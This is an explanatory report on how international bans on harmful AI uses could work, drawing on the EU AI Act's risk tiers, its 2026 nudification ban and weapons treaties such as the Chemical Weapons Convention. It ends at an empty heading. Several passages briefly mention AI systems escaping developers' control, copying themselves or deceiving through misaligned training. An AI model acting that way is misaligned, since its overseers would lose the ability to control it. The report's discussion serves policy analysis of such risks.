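# International bans on harmful uses of AI: how they would work and which risks they miss

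## What a ban on uses is, and the three kinds of risk it faces

An international ban on harmful uses of AI would be a treaty in which states agree to forbid particular uses of AI systems, while the systems themselves stay legal to build, sell and own. No global treaty of this kind exists. The closest precedents are the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that prohibits a short list of AI practices across the European Union, and the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons but allow peaceful work in chemistry and biology.

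The main alternative to banning harmful uses of AI is to limit how developers build it. A rule against using AI to make a chemical weapon is a *use-based control*, which applies to what someone uses a system for, regardless of how the developer built it or what else it can do. A rule against training an AI model above a certain size is a *development control*, which applies to building or training a system, whatever anyone will use it for. A company that trains an enormous model to search for cancer drugs breaks only the size rule, while a militant group that gets help with a nerve agent from a small, old model breaks only the weapon rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes one proposed size rule, a scheme to stop every training run beyond a critical amount of computing power, counted in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a processor performs.

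### One model, many ends

The choice between these controls would hardly matter for software with a single job. Banning the use of a program that only picks missile targets is more or less the same as banning the program. The choice matters for the most capable AI because it is general-purpose. A *general-purpose AI model* can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products.

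*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, explains how developers make an AI model. A training process runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through a network and adjusts the strength of its internal connections, the "weights", when it makes mistakes. The network gradually picks up patterns that carry over from one task to another, so programmers do not write instructions for each task. Nothing in those patterns separates good purposes from bad ones. A model that writes working code can help to write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack.

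Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators, give examples of how the same capability can serve both good and harmful uses. The skill that produces a phishing email also drafts honest marketing copy, and detailed discussion of virology can help a vaccine project or a bioweapons project, depending on who is asking and why. They acknowledge exceptions, such as the production of child sexual abuse material, which does harm in any context, but think these are rare. For everything else, they describe a trade-off. Controls far up the supply chain restrict what AI can do without anyone having to examine particular uses, so they may block the vaccine project along with the bioweapon. Controls nearer the user can forbid the bioweapon and allow the vaccine, but they require someone to monitor what people do, which is hard at scale.

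A model is also distinct from a *system*. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* describes the model as the core software, a set of numerical weights, and the system as the product around it, with its interface, data pipelines and guardrails. A purpose usually belongs to a system or to the person using it. According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act was based on the intended purpose of a system. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, because it may underlie a hospital's records software and a fraudster's chatbot at the same time.

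### What a treaty binds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever it is called. After a text is adopted, each state must still consent to be bound, either by signing it or, where the treaty requires, by ratifying it, which confirms its consent to the other states. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Once the treaty is in force for a state, that state must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

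A state may also join a treaty with a *reservation*, a statement that excludes or changes a provision for that state alone, unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. If a treaty consists of a list of banned uses, a government might join but exempt itself from the ban on the one use it cares about.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and companies are not parties. Leaving out companies is a problem for AI because corporate labs design almost all of the most powerful models, as Baker (2024) notes in *International law and advanced AI*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. A binding regime therefore needs a way to bind companies too. One way is to require each party to implement the treaty through its domestic law. A treaty could also impose duties on corporations directly, though this is less common,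 and Baker expects that states would still do most of the enforcement.

Most international rules on AI are weaker than this. Baker wrote in 2024 that the bulk of them were "soft law", meaning declarations and principles that create no legal obligation. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025, but that the practice remained largely voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions beginning to turn parts of it into law. A company can rewrite its own framework, and a government that abandons a declaration may face political consequences but breaks no legal duty. A document's title does not settle whether it is legally binding, and the UN's International Law Commission is working on how to draw the distinction. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented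 the commission with five draft conclusions from its drafting committee in June.

### Uses, development and inputs

Baker focuses on where binding rules could apply, and he identifies three places. States could control *uses* by forbidding the most harmful ones and adding to the list as they agree on others. They could control *development*, for instance by requiring labs to protect model weights from theft, pass agreed safety tests before release, or notify other states before training a very advanced system. Or they could control *industrial inputs*. Of the three main inputs (computing power, data and algorithms), Baker thinks computing power is the easiest to control because it depends on physical chips, which officials can count, track and withhold, and whose supply chain is exceptionally concentrated.

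Controls on chips could also support a ban on uses, since states could deny chips to a country that broke the ban. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that international proposals of this kind are still at a conceptual or early negotiating stage and depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough.

The list is not complete. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which is about American law, proposes regulating the large developer itself. A firm that spent more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research would face rules on its conduct as a whole, including its security and its internal use of its own models.

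Use-based control appeals to Baker because it is simple. If a use is harmful enough, states can ban it. He expects such a regime to significantly reduce deliberate misuse, but "its impact in reducing other forms of AI risk is less clear." An advanced system may malfunction or escape its developers' control, whatever it is being used for. A treaty could remove part of the danger by keeping AI out of certain critical infrastructure altogether, but it would not address unexpected failures in the applications it permits.

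The hopeful half of this thesis assumes that a state can find and punish people who misuse AI, but Curl and Rozenshtein note that many of the people behind AI harms are anonymous or in another country. On the doubtful half, Ball and Ramakrishnan go further than Baker. They argue that risks such as deception and misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) are by their nature unsuited to control at the point of use, because the dangerous properties get into the model during training, users can seldom detect them, and the users may themselves be the victims. Baker also writes mostly about malfunction and loss of control, and says little about harm from competition among firms and states, where there may be even fewer specific uses to forbid.

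### Misuse, accident and structure

In 2019, analysts usually divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) thought this division left out a great deal, and they added a structural perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI*.

*Misuse risk* is the risk that someone will deliberately use AI to cause harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define it somewhat more broadly, to include unethical use in general, with malicious use as the clearest case. An everyday example is a fraudster who sends realistic fake audio to trick people into giving up their passwords.

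*Accident risk* is the risk of unintended harm from an AI system that malfunctions or escapes its operators' control. For example, a self-driving car might misread the road and hit something.

*Structural risk* is harm from the incentives and conditions that AI creates, where no single actor intends the harm and no single system has to fail. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention privacy as one case. If AI makes personal data cheaper to gather and easier to profit from, every shop and app has a reason to collect a little more, and people can lose most of their privacy even though no one set out to take it. Their historical parallel is the European railways before 1914. Interlocking timetables, working as intended, pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, and on one interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped cause the First World War.

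Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from the others by asking what would change if one person behaved better. The fraud would not happen if the fraudster were stopped, and the car might brake in time if its engineer were more careful. A structural risk would stay roughly the same if only one actor changed their behaviour. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

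A ban on uses fits some of these examples much better than others. A rule against using AI for fraud covers exactly what the fraudster is doing. Most states would want to permit driving, so the crash happens during a legal use. Each shop is doing something ordinary, so a ban would have to specify how much of it is too much.

Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks in nearly the same way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Bengio and colleagues examine two of them, labour market disruption and damage to people's ability to make their own choices. (The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) Systemic and structural risk overlap but are not the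 same. Pressure on developers to put speed ahead of safety is a structural problem in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, but Bengio and colleagues treat it as one of the obstacles to managing risk, not as a systemic risk.

### Negligence and other mixed cases

Some researchers think the terms "accident" and "misuse" do harm. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, expected risks to human survival to come mainly from reckless or negligent deployment. In Krueger's view, calling such an outcome an "accident" makes it sound unforeseeable and lets the people responsible off too lightly, while calling it "misuse" suggests that a villain wanted it. Krueger instead describes developers who are somewhat selfish and willing to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large gain to themselves.

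The replies to the post were mostly about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes pointed out that people get blamed for accidents all the time, and that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was a more forgiving term, since it implies that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, and later explained that the main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. Byrnes agreed with that objection. If two countries each use AI to win a war and the crossfire wipes out humanity, the AI has done what its makers wanted, and neither government was necessarily a "bad actor".

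Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018 shows how much the categories can overlap. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators then found the car had detected the victim early enough to prevent the crash by emergency braking. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash was an accident, since nobody wanted a death, but it was also arguably negligent, and the pressure behind it was structural.

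For this reason *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk. On that view it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, only how much incentives contribute to a given risk. A commenter on the post offered a finer scale from the law:

- intent;
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect;
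- recklessness, where there is a known chance of harm;
- negligence, where the person should have known of the chance;
- accident, where nobody could have expected them to know.

For judging a ban on uses, the most important distinction on this scale is between intended harm and everything below it. A rule that forbids using AI *in order to* do something applies to people who have that purpose. Reckless and careless people usually have some other purpose, often a lawful one, and a ban applies to them only if its wording does not depend on intent. "Accident risk" is therefore used here for every harm that no one intended, including harm from gross negligence, without implying that anyone is or isn't to blame. "Structural risk" is used for cases where replacing one careless actor with a careful one would leave the danger about the same. The same event can fall under more than one heading.

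That overlap sometimes works in a ban's favour. Rob Bensinger, answering Byrnes in the comments under Krueger's post, imagined someone who uses an advanced AI to try to become a dictator and fails to control it. He counted the result as an accident, since what the person wanted no longer matters once the AI is out of control. But the attempt began as misuse, so a ban that stopped it would also have prevented the accident.

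## How the EU AI Act sorts uses into tiers

The EU AI Act is the fullest working example of use-based control. It sorts uses of AI into *risk tiers*, groups of uses that the law treats the same way, and so bans a few practices and sets conditions on many more. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. A company that wants to sell an AI system in the EU answers a series of questions to find the system's tier.

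### Finding the tier

The company first checks whether Article 5 bans the practice. If it does, the company may not sell the system for that use, and nobody within the Act's scope may use it that way.

If Article 5 does not apply, the company turns to Article 6, which makes a system high-risk in either of two ways. The first applies when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the existing EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product. These laws cover goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and the Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second way is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The list includes software that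 scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan.

Under Article 6(3), a system with a use on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow clerical task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals. The provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system, and national authorities may ask to see the assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to shorten the registration form but kept these duties.

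The company then checks Article 50, which sets transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must generally disclose that it is one. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, so the tiers overlap a little.

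Uses outside the higher tiers face almost no rules. *AI Act overview* (2024), a summary of the Act's final text, gives video games and spam filters as examples. According to the summary, most AI on the EU market fell into this group in 2021, when the Commission drafted the law, but generative AI was changing this.

Most of these questions depend on a system's *intended purpose*, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Text-sorting software is high-risk if its maker sells it for screening job applicants, but the same software is free of rules if sold for organising recipes. The product route also includes a test based on the effects of failure, which is better suited to accidents than a test of purpose. Under the 2026 amendments, a component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, even if its maker offers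 it purely as a convenience.

### The eight original bans

The first version of Article 5, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans, with some exceptions, AI that does any of the following:

- distorts people's decisions through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm;
- exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation with similar results;
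- gives people social scores that lead to certain kinds of bad treatment;
- predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- builds facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
- infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorts individuals by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs or sexuality;
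- identifies people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement.

Legislators banned practices that violate fundamental rights. Governments, employers or ordinary businesses might otherwise adopt most of these practices openly. Nothing on the list concerns building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A treaty aimed at catastrophic misuse would need a different list, though it could follow the Act's drafting.

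The ban on social scoring applies to public and private actors, and covers selling a scoring system as well as using one. Such a system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. Whatever the scorer's purpose, the system is banned if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

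Suppose a bank uses customers' repayment records to decide who gets a loan. The data and the decision both concern credit, so the first effect is absent. If the refusals are proportionate, the second is absent too, and the bank's system is high-risk but legal. If a school used the same score to turn away a customer's child, it would probably break the ban. There is no list of exceptions, because the two effects already narrow the ban. They also leave a lot to judgement, so Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

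**Real-time biometric identification.** The Act's ban covers only the use of this technology by law enforcement, in real time and in publicly accessible spaces. A company may still sell the equipment, and a shop that scans its customers' faces must instead follow data protection law. Police use of the same software on recorded footage falls in the high-risk tier.

The purpose of the search then determines whether an exception applies. Police may use live identification, where strictly necessary, to look for missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in an offence that is listed in a separate annex and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

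Even then, the police can run such searches only if their member state has passed a law allowing them, and a state may choose a stricter law or none. The police force must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, it can start before getting approval if it requests it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results. No one may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based only on the system's output.

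This amounts to a licensing scheme that bans the practice by default. It suits cases where states want to stop a practice in general but will not give it up entirely. The drawback is that someone must check the stated purpose of each exception, which is easier with a police force that answers to a court than it would be with a foreign intelligence service.

### Conditions on high-risk uses

Article 9 deals directly with accidents by requiring providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious those dangers are in normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and test the system. Once the system is on the market, they must collect data on its performance and revise the assessment.

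Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output, and stop it. Article 15 requires the system to be suitably accurate, cope with errors and faults (for example, by having backups), and resist attacks such as tampering with its training data. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

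According to the European Union's 2026 amendments, the requirements address bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, outside attacks and lack of transparency. Only the attacks involve a person who means harm. A use-based law can therefore address malfunction if it imposes conditions as well as bans. Baker's doubts about accident risk apply fully only to a treaty that copies the bans in Article 5 and leaves out Article 6.

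The high-risk duties, however, cover only the uses on the list. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects older applicants, its provider should have tested for that. If a general office assistant misreads an instruction and deletes a client's records, the harm may be as great, but none of these duties apply unless the assistant was doing a listed job. The list also depends on legislators predicting where failures will matter, which is harder than naming purposes they dislike.

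### Fines and exclusions

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out the penalties. A banned practice can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the marking duty or the high-risk duties, the limits are €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies, so a small firm with a turnover of €1 million would face at most €70,000 for a banned practice. That may be a mild penalty for a business whose whole income comes from the banned use.

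Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. National security remains the responsibility of each member state. Autonomous weapons and intelligence services' surveillance tools therefore fall into no tier, although they are among the uses that negotiators of an arms control treaty would most want to cover. The Act does apply if an agency uses a military system for ordinary policing.

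The Act also excludes systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. It excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market too, except for tests under real-world conditions. A laboratory can build a system for a banned purpose without breaking Article 5, provided nobody sells it or puts it to use. These exclusions follow from the Act's focus on controlling uses, and they mean that the tiers do not address accidents during development.

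The Act also places no duties on people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home may therefore fall outside the Act, depending on how courts read "purely personal", leaving criminal law to deal with them.

### How the lists change

The Commission must review both the bans in Article 5 and the high-risk uses in Annex III every year, but its power to change the two lists differs. Under Article 7, the Commission can itself add a use to Annex III if the use belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that period by three more.

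The Commission cannot change the bans by delegated act. The European Union's updated list of delegated powers includes Articles 6 and 7 but not Article 5, which contains the bans. Adding a ban requires a full legislative amendment, which Parliament and the Council must both accept. This protects businesses from having their products outlawed by administrative decision, and it prevents the Commission from dropping a ban on its own. Legislators used the full procedure for the first time in 2026.

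### The ban on nudification

*EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. In mid-January, members of the European Parliament called for the AI Act to ban tools that generate such images, according to *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (Werner, 2026). None of the Act's eight existing bans mentioned sexual images.

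On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation under another law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That law concerns what platforms do about risks, and politicians disagreed about whether existing rules allowed an outright ban on deepfake apps. IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* quotes the Slovak MEP Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, who thought the EU needed to go further.

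Members of Parliament added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a bill the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal in May, Parliament gave final approval in June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

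That is a little over eight months from Parliament's first vote to application, and less than eleven from the calls in January. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The ban moved fast partly because it was included in the omnibus, which was urgent. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the negotiators wanted the omnibus in place before 2 August, when the high-risk rules were due to start. A future ban might have to wait for its own bill.

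#### Output, purpose and safeguards

The amendment adds two points to Article 5, so the Commission now counts nine bans and some guides count ten. The first covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law gives someone, such as police investigating a crime, a right to produce it.

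Both bans therefore begin with an *output*. Whether producing that output breaks the law then depends on who is responsible.

A provider breaks the ban if generating the material is the system's intended purpose, as with an app that advertises its ability to undress people in photographs. A provider without that aim also breaks the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

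A *deployer*, meaning an organisation or person who uses the system in a professional capacity, breaks the ban only if they use the system in order to make the forbidden material, so producing it by accident is not a breach.

A company that sells an image generator to fashion retailers breaks the ban if ordinary prompts reliably undress the fashion models and it has installed no filter, even if it never wanted such pictures. A retailer that uses the generator for clothing adverts does nothing illegal, even if it knows the filter is missing. If one of the retailer's employees gets around a good filter to make a nude of a colleague, the employee breaks the ban, but the company that sells the generator probably does not, as long as it responds properly once it learns of the workaround.

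Legislators can write a ban that covers carelessness as well as intent. The Act's rule for deployers applies only to those who intend the harm, but its rule for providers also covers careless firms. The provider rule works like a product safety standard, in that regulators must decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough. According to the preamble to the EU's amendments, adequate measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The preamble's examples include filters, abuse detection, cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse requests. Developers do the last two while building the model, so a firm that wants to comply may have to change how it trains, even though the preamble states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability.

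The ban excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies, medical simulations made with the patient's consent, and edits that do not increase exposure, such as changing the background. These limits address the objection that a ban on an output will catch art and medicine along with abuse.

#### The first days

There is very little evidence so far about the ban's effects. One day after the ban started to apply, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. It is too early to call the ban a failure, but the websites' owners had known since July when it would start to apply.

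Enforcers were not fully ready either. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, and that Belgium's law to appoint the authorities was still awaiting a vote. The Commission began with app distributors, demanding that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep such apps off their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). Its guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026), so companies must judge for themselves which safeguards are adequate.

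### The delay to the high-risk duties

The same omnibus that added a ban postponed the conditions on high-risk uses. The Act's main parts now start as follows:

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marking by systems already on sale) | 2 August 2026 |
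| Bans on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | new |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The European Union said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards arrived. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that legislators instead chose fixed dates, which will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

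Critics attacked the change from opposite sides. The digital rights group EDRi objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that people would wait longer for important safeguards, and that the omnibus weakened or complicated other protections, including those on sensitive personal data and real-world testing. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are more cosmetic than real, delaying the problem without solving it. The two complaints are compatible, since a delay can leave people without protection and still fail to make the rules easier to follow.

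The gap may last beyond the date the duties begin, because a high-risk system already on the market by then can generally stay there without complying until its maker significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

In December 2026, the Act's bans apply, but its main protections against malfunction are not yet in force. Although existing product safety law still covers a faulty medical device, the specific duties on robustness and human oversight for recruitment and credit-scoring tools are a year away. A ban needs little more than a legal text and an enforcer, while rules about how well a system must work also need standards, assessors and test methods. A treaty that added such rules to its bans would need all of these in far more countries.

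### General-purpose models, which fit no tier

One chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models regardless of how they are used. The Commission's 2021 draft did not contain this chapter. Because that draft relied on intended purpose, a provider could avoid every tier by saying that its model was for general use. If legislators had instead called a model high-risk because someone might build a recruitment tool with it, nearly every large model would have been high-risk. The question of how to regulate these models became hard for legislators to put off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament was still working on its version of the law.

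A small firm that builds a hospital tool on another company's model is responsible for the tool's accuracy, but it may know little about the model's weaknesses because it did not train the model. Article 53 therefore requires model providers to give such firms technical information.

The last reason was that some dangers come from what a model can do, regardless of the product it is in. The Act's preamble mentions help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and unintended problems in keeping a model in line with human intent. The first two are misuse, but the others are accidents that would not appear on any list of uses.

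France, Germany and Italy disagreed with this reasoning. In a joint paper in November 2023, they argued that the risks lay in AI's applications, not in the technology itself, and proposed codes of conduct for model developers instead of binding rules with penalties. A month later, negotiators reached a compromise. Under it, all providers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

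The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A provider can contest this, and the Commission can add a model trained with less computation based on other evidence of its capabilities. If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. These rules come close to controlling development, but the duties apply only if the provider places the model on the EU market, and no amount of training is illegal in itself.

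Computing power is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is, but officials can apply it before anyone has decided what the model is for. The Commission can also change the computing threshold by delegated act unless Parliament or the Council objects, but it cannot change the list of banned uses that way.

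## How weapons treaties forbid a purpose and leave the technology legal

States have more experience using treaties to ban harmful uses of weapons than of anything else. A weapons treaty can forbid states to use, possess, produce, develop or transfer a weapon. A state breaks a ban on use only when it attacks, but it breaks a ban on development or possession much earlier, when other states may still have time to react.

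### Which acts a treaty forbids

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, but it lets its parties make and store them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying that the protocol would stop binding them if any country broke it, as Lamberth and Scharre recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In effect they promised not to use gas first, and they kept stocks so they could retaliate.

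The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention also restricts use. American aircraft had seeded clouds over Vietnam to wash out enemy supply routes, and the convention bans hostile use of such techniques if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Peaceful weather modification stays legal, and a government may own the aircraft, chemicals and expertise as long as it does not use them this way against another party to the treaty.

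The 1997 landmine treaty bans anti-personnel mines as a class but leaves the explosives used in them legal. Its parties may not use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer the mines, and they have four years to destroy the ones they own, apart from a few kept for training people to clear minefields. The ban does not need to specify a purpose, because the mines have no peaceful use.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons. Lamberth and Scharre describe it as an attempt to keep states from getting the technology behind a weapon, so it is closer to a control on development than a ban on uses.

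A ban on a harmful use of AI could copy the 1977 Environmental Modification Convention, which bans hostile use of a technology but not its possession, since no government will destroy its general-purpose models as it would destroy its landmines. But under such a treaty, other states would have no violation to object to until someone attacks. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and still leaves chemistry legal.

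### The purpose test

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for AI because many of the ingredients, machines and factories used to make chemical weapons also have civilian uses, as AI does. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that the treaty's parties comply.

Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* commits states never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" are consistent with that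 purpose. This is the *purpose test*, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion.

The treaty permits four groups of purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

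The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention defines only the purposes it allows, not "chemical weapons purposes", so a new poison can still fall under the ban even if nobody thought to name it. Lamberth and Scharre note that states had outlawed poison gas before the First World War, but only when it was delivered by projectiles. Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 was therefore technically allowed.

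The same reasoning shaped the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The ban covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently in combat, and sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre think this wording spared states from predicting how lasers would develop, and they consider the ban a success so far.

A permitted purpose can be vague. Police may fire tear gas at rioters, but an army that uses the same gas as a method of warfare breaks the treaty. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Whether this counted as law enforcement was disputed, and the parties decided only in 2021, by a vote, that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement. An AI treaty with an exception for policing would probably lead to similar disputes.

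The condition on types and quantities makes the test depend less on what a government says about itself. Outsiders, who cannot observe intentions, can ask whether a stated purpose requires a particular chemical in a particular amount.

### The schedules

The convention's annexed lists of chemicals, called *schedules*, set out what states must report and open to inspection. The three schedules sort chemicals by danger and usefulness. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but are not made commercially on a large scale, and industry may make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must also report.

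| Chemicals | Examples | Must declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g in most cases | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, PFIB | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
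| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial compounds | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The tiers resemble those of the EU AI Act, but Article 5 of the Act bans only the practices it lists, so a harmful practice missing from the list is legal under that article. The convention's schedules, by contrast, only determine who has to report and admit inspectors, and the text states that they do not define chemical weapons.

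Water companies everywhere use chlorine, and it is in none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Using it as a weapon still breaches the treaty as much as using sarin does. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the towns of Saraqib and Douma in 2018. The parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

The convention limits the amount and production of Schedule 1 chemicals as well as their purpose. A state may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective work, and may hold no more than one tonne in total. It must make most of them at a single small facility, in reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres. A government that kept two tonnes of sarin would break the rules even if it used the sarin only to test gas masks.

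### Phosgene by the numbers

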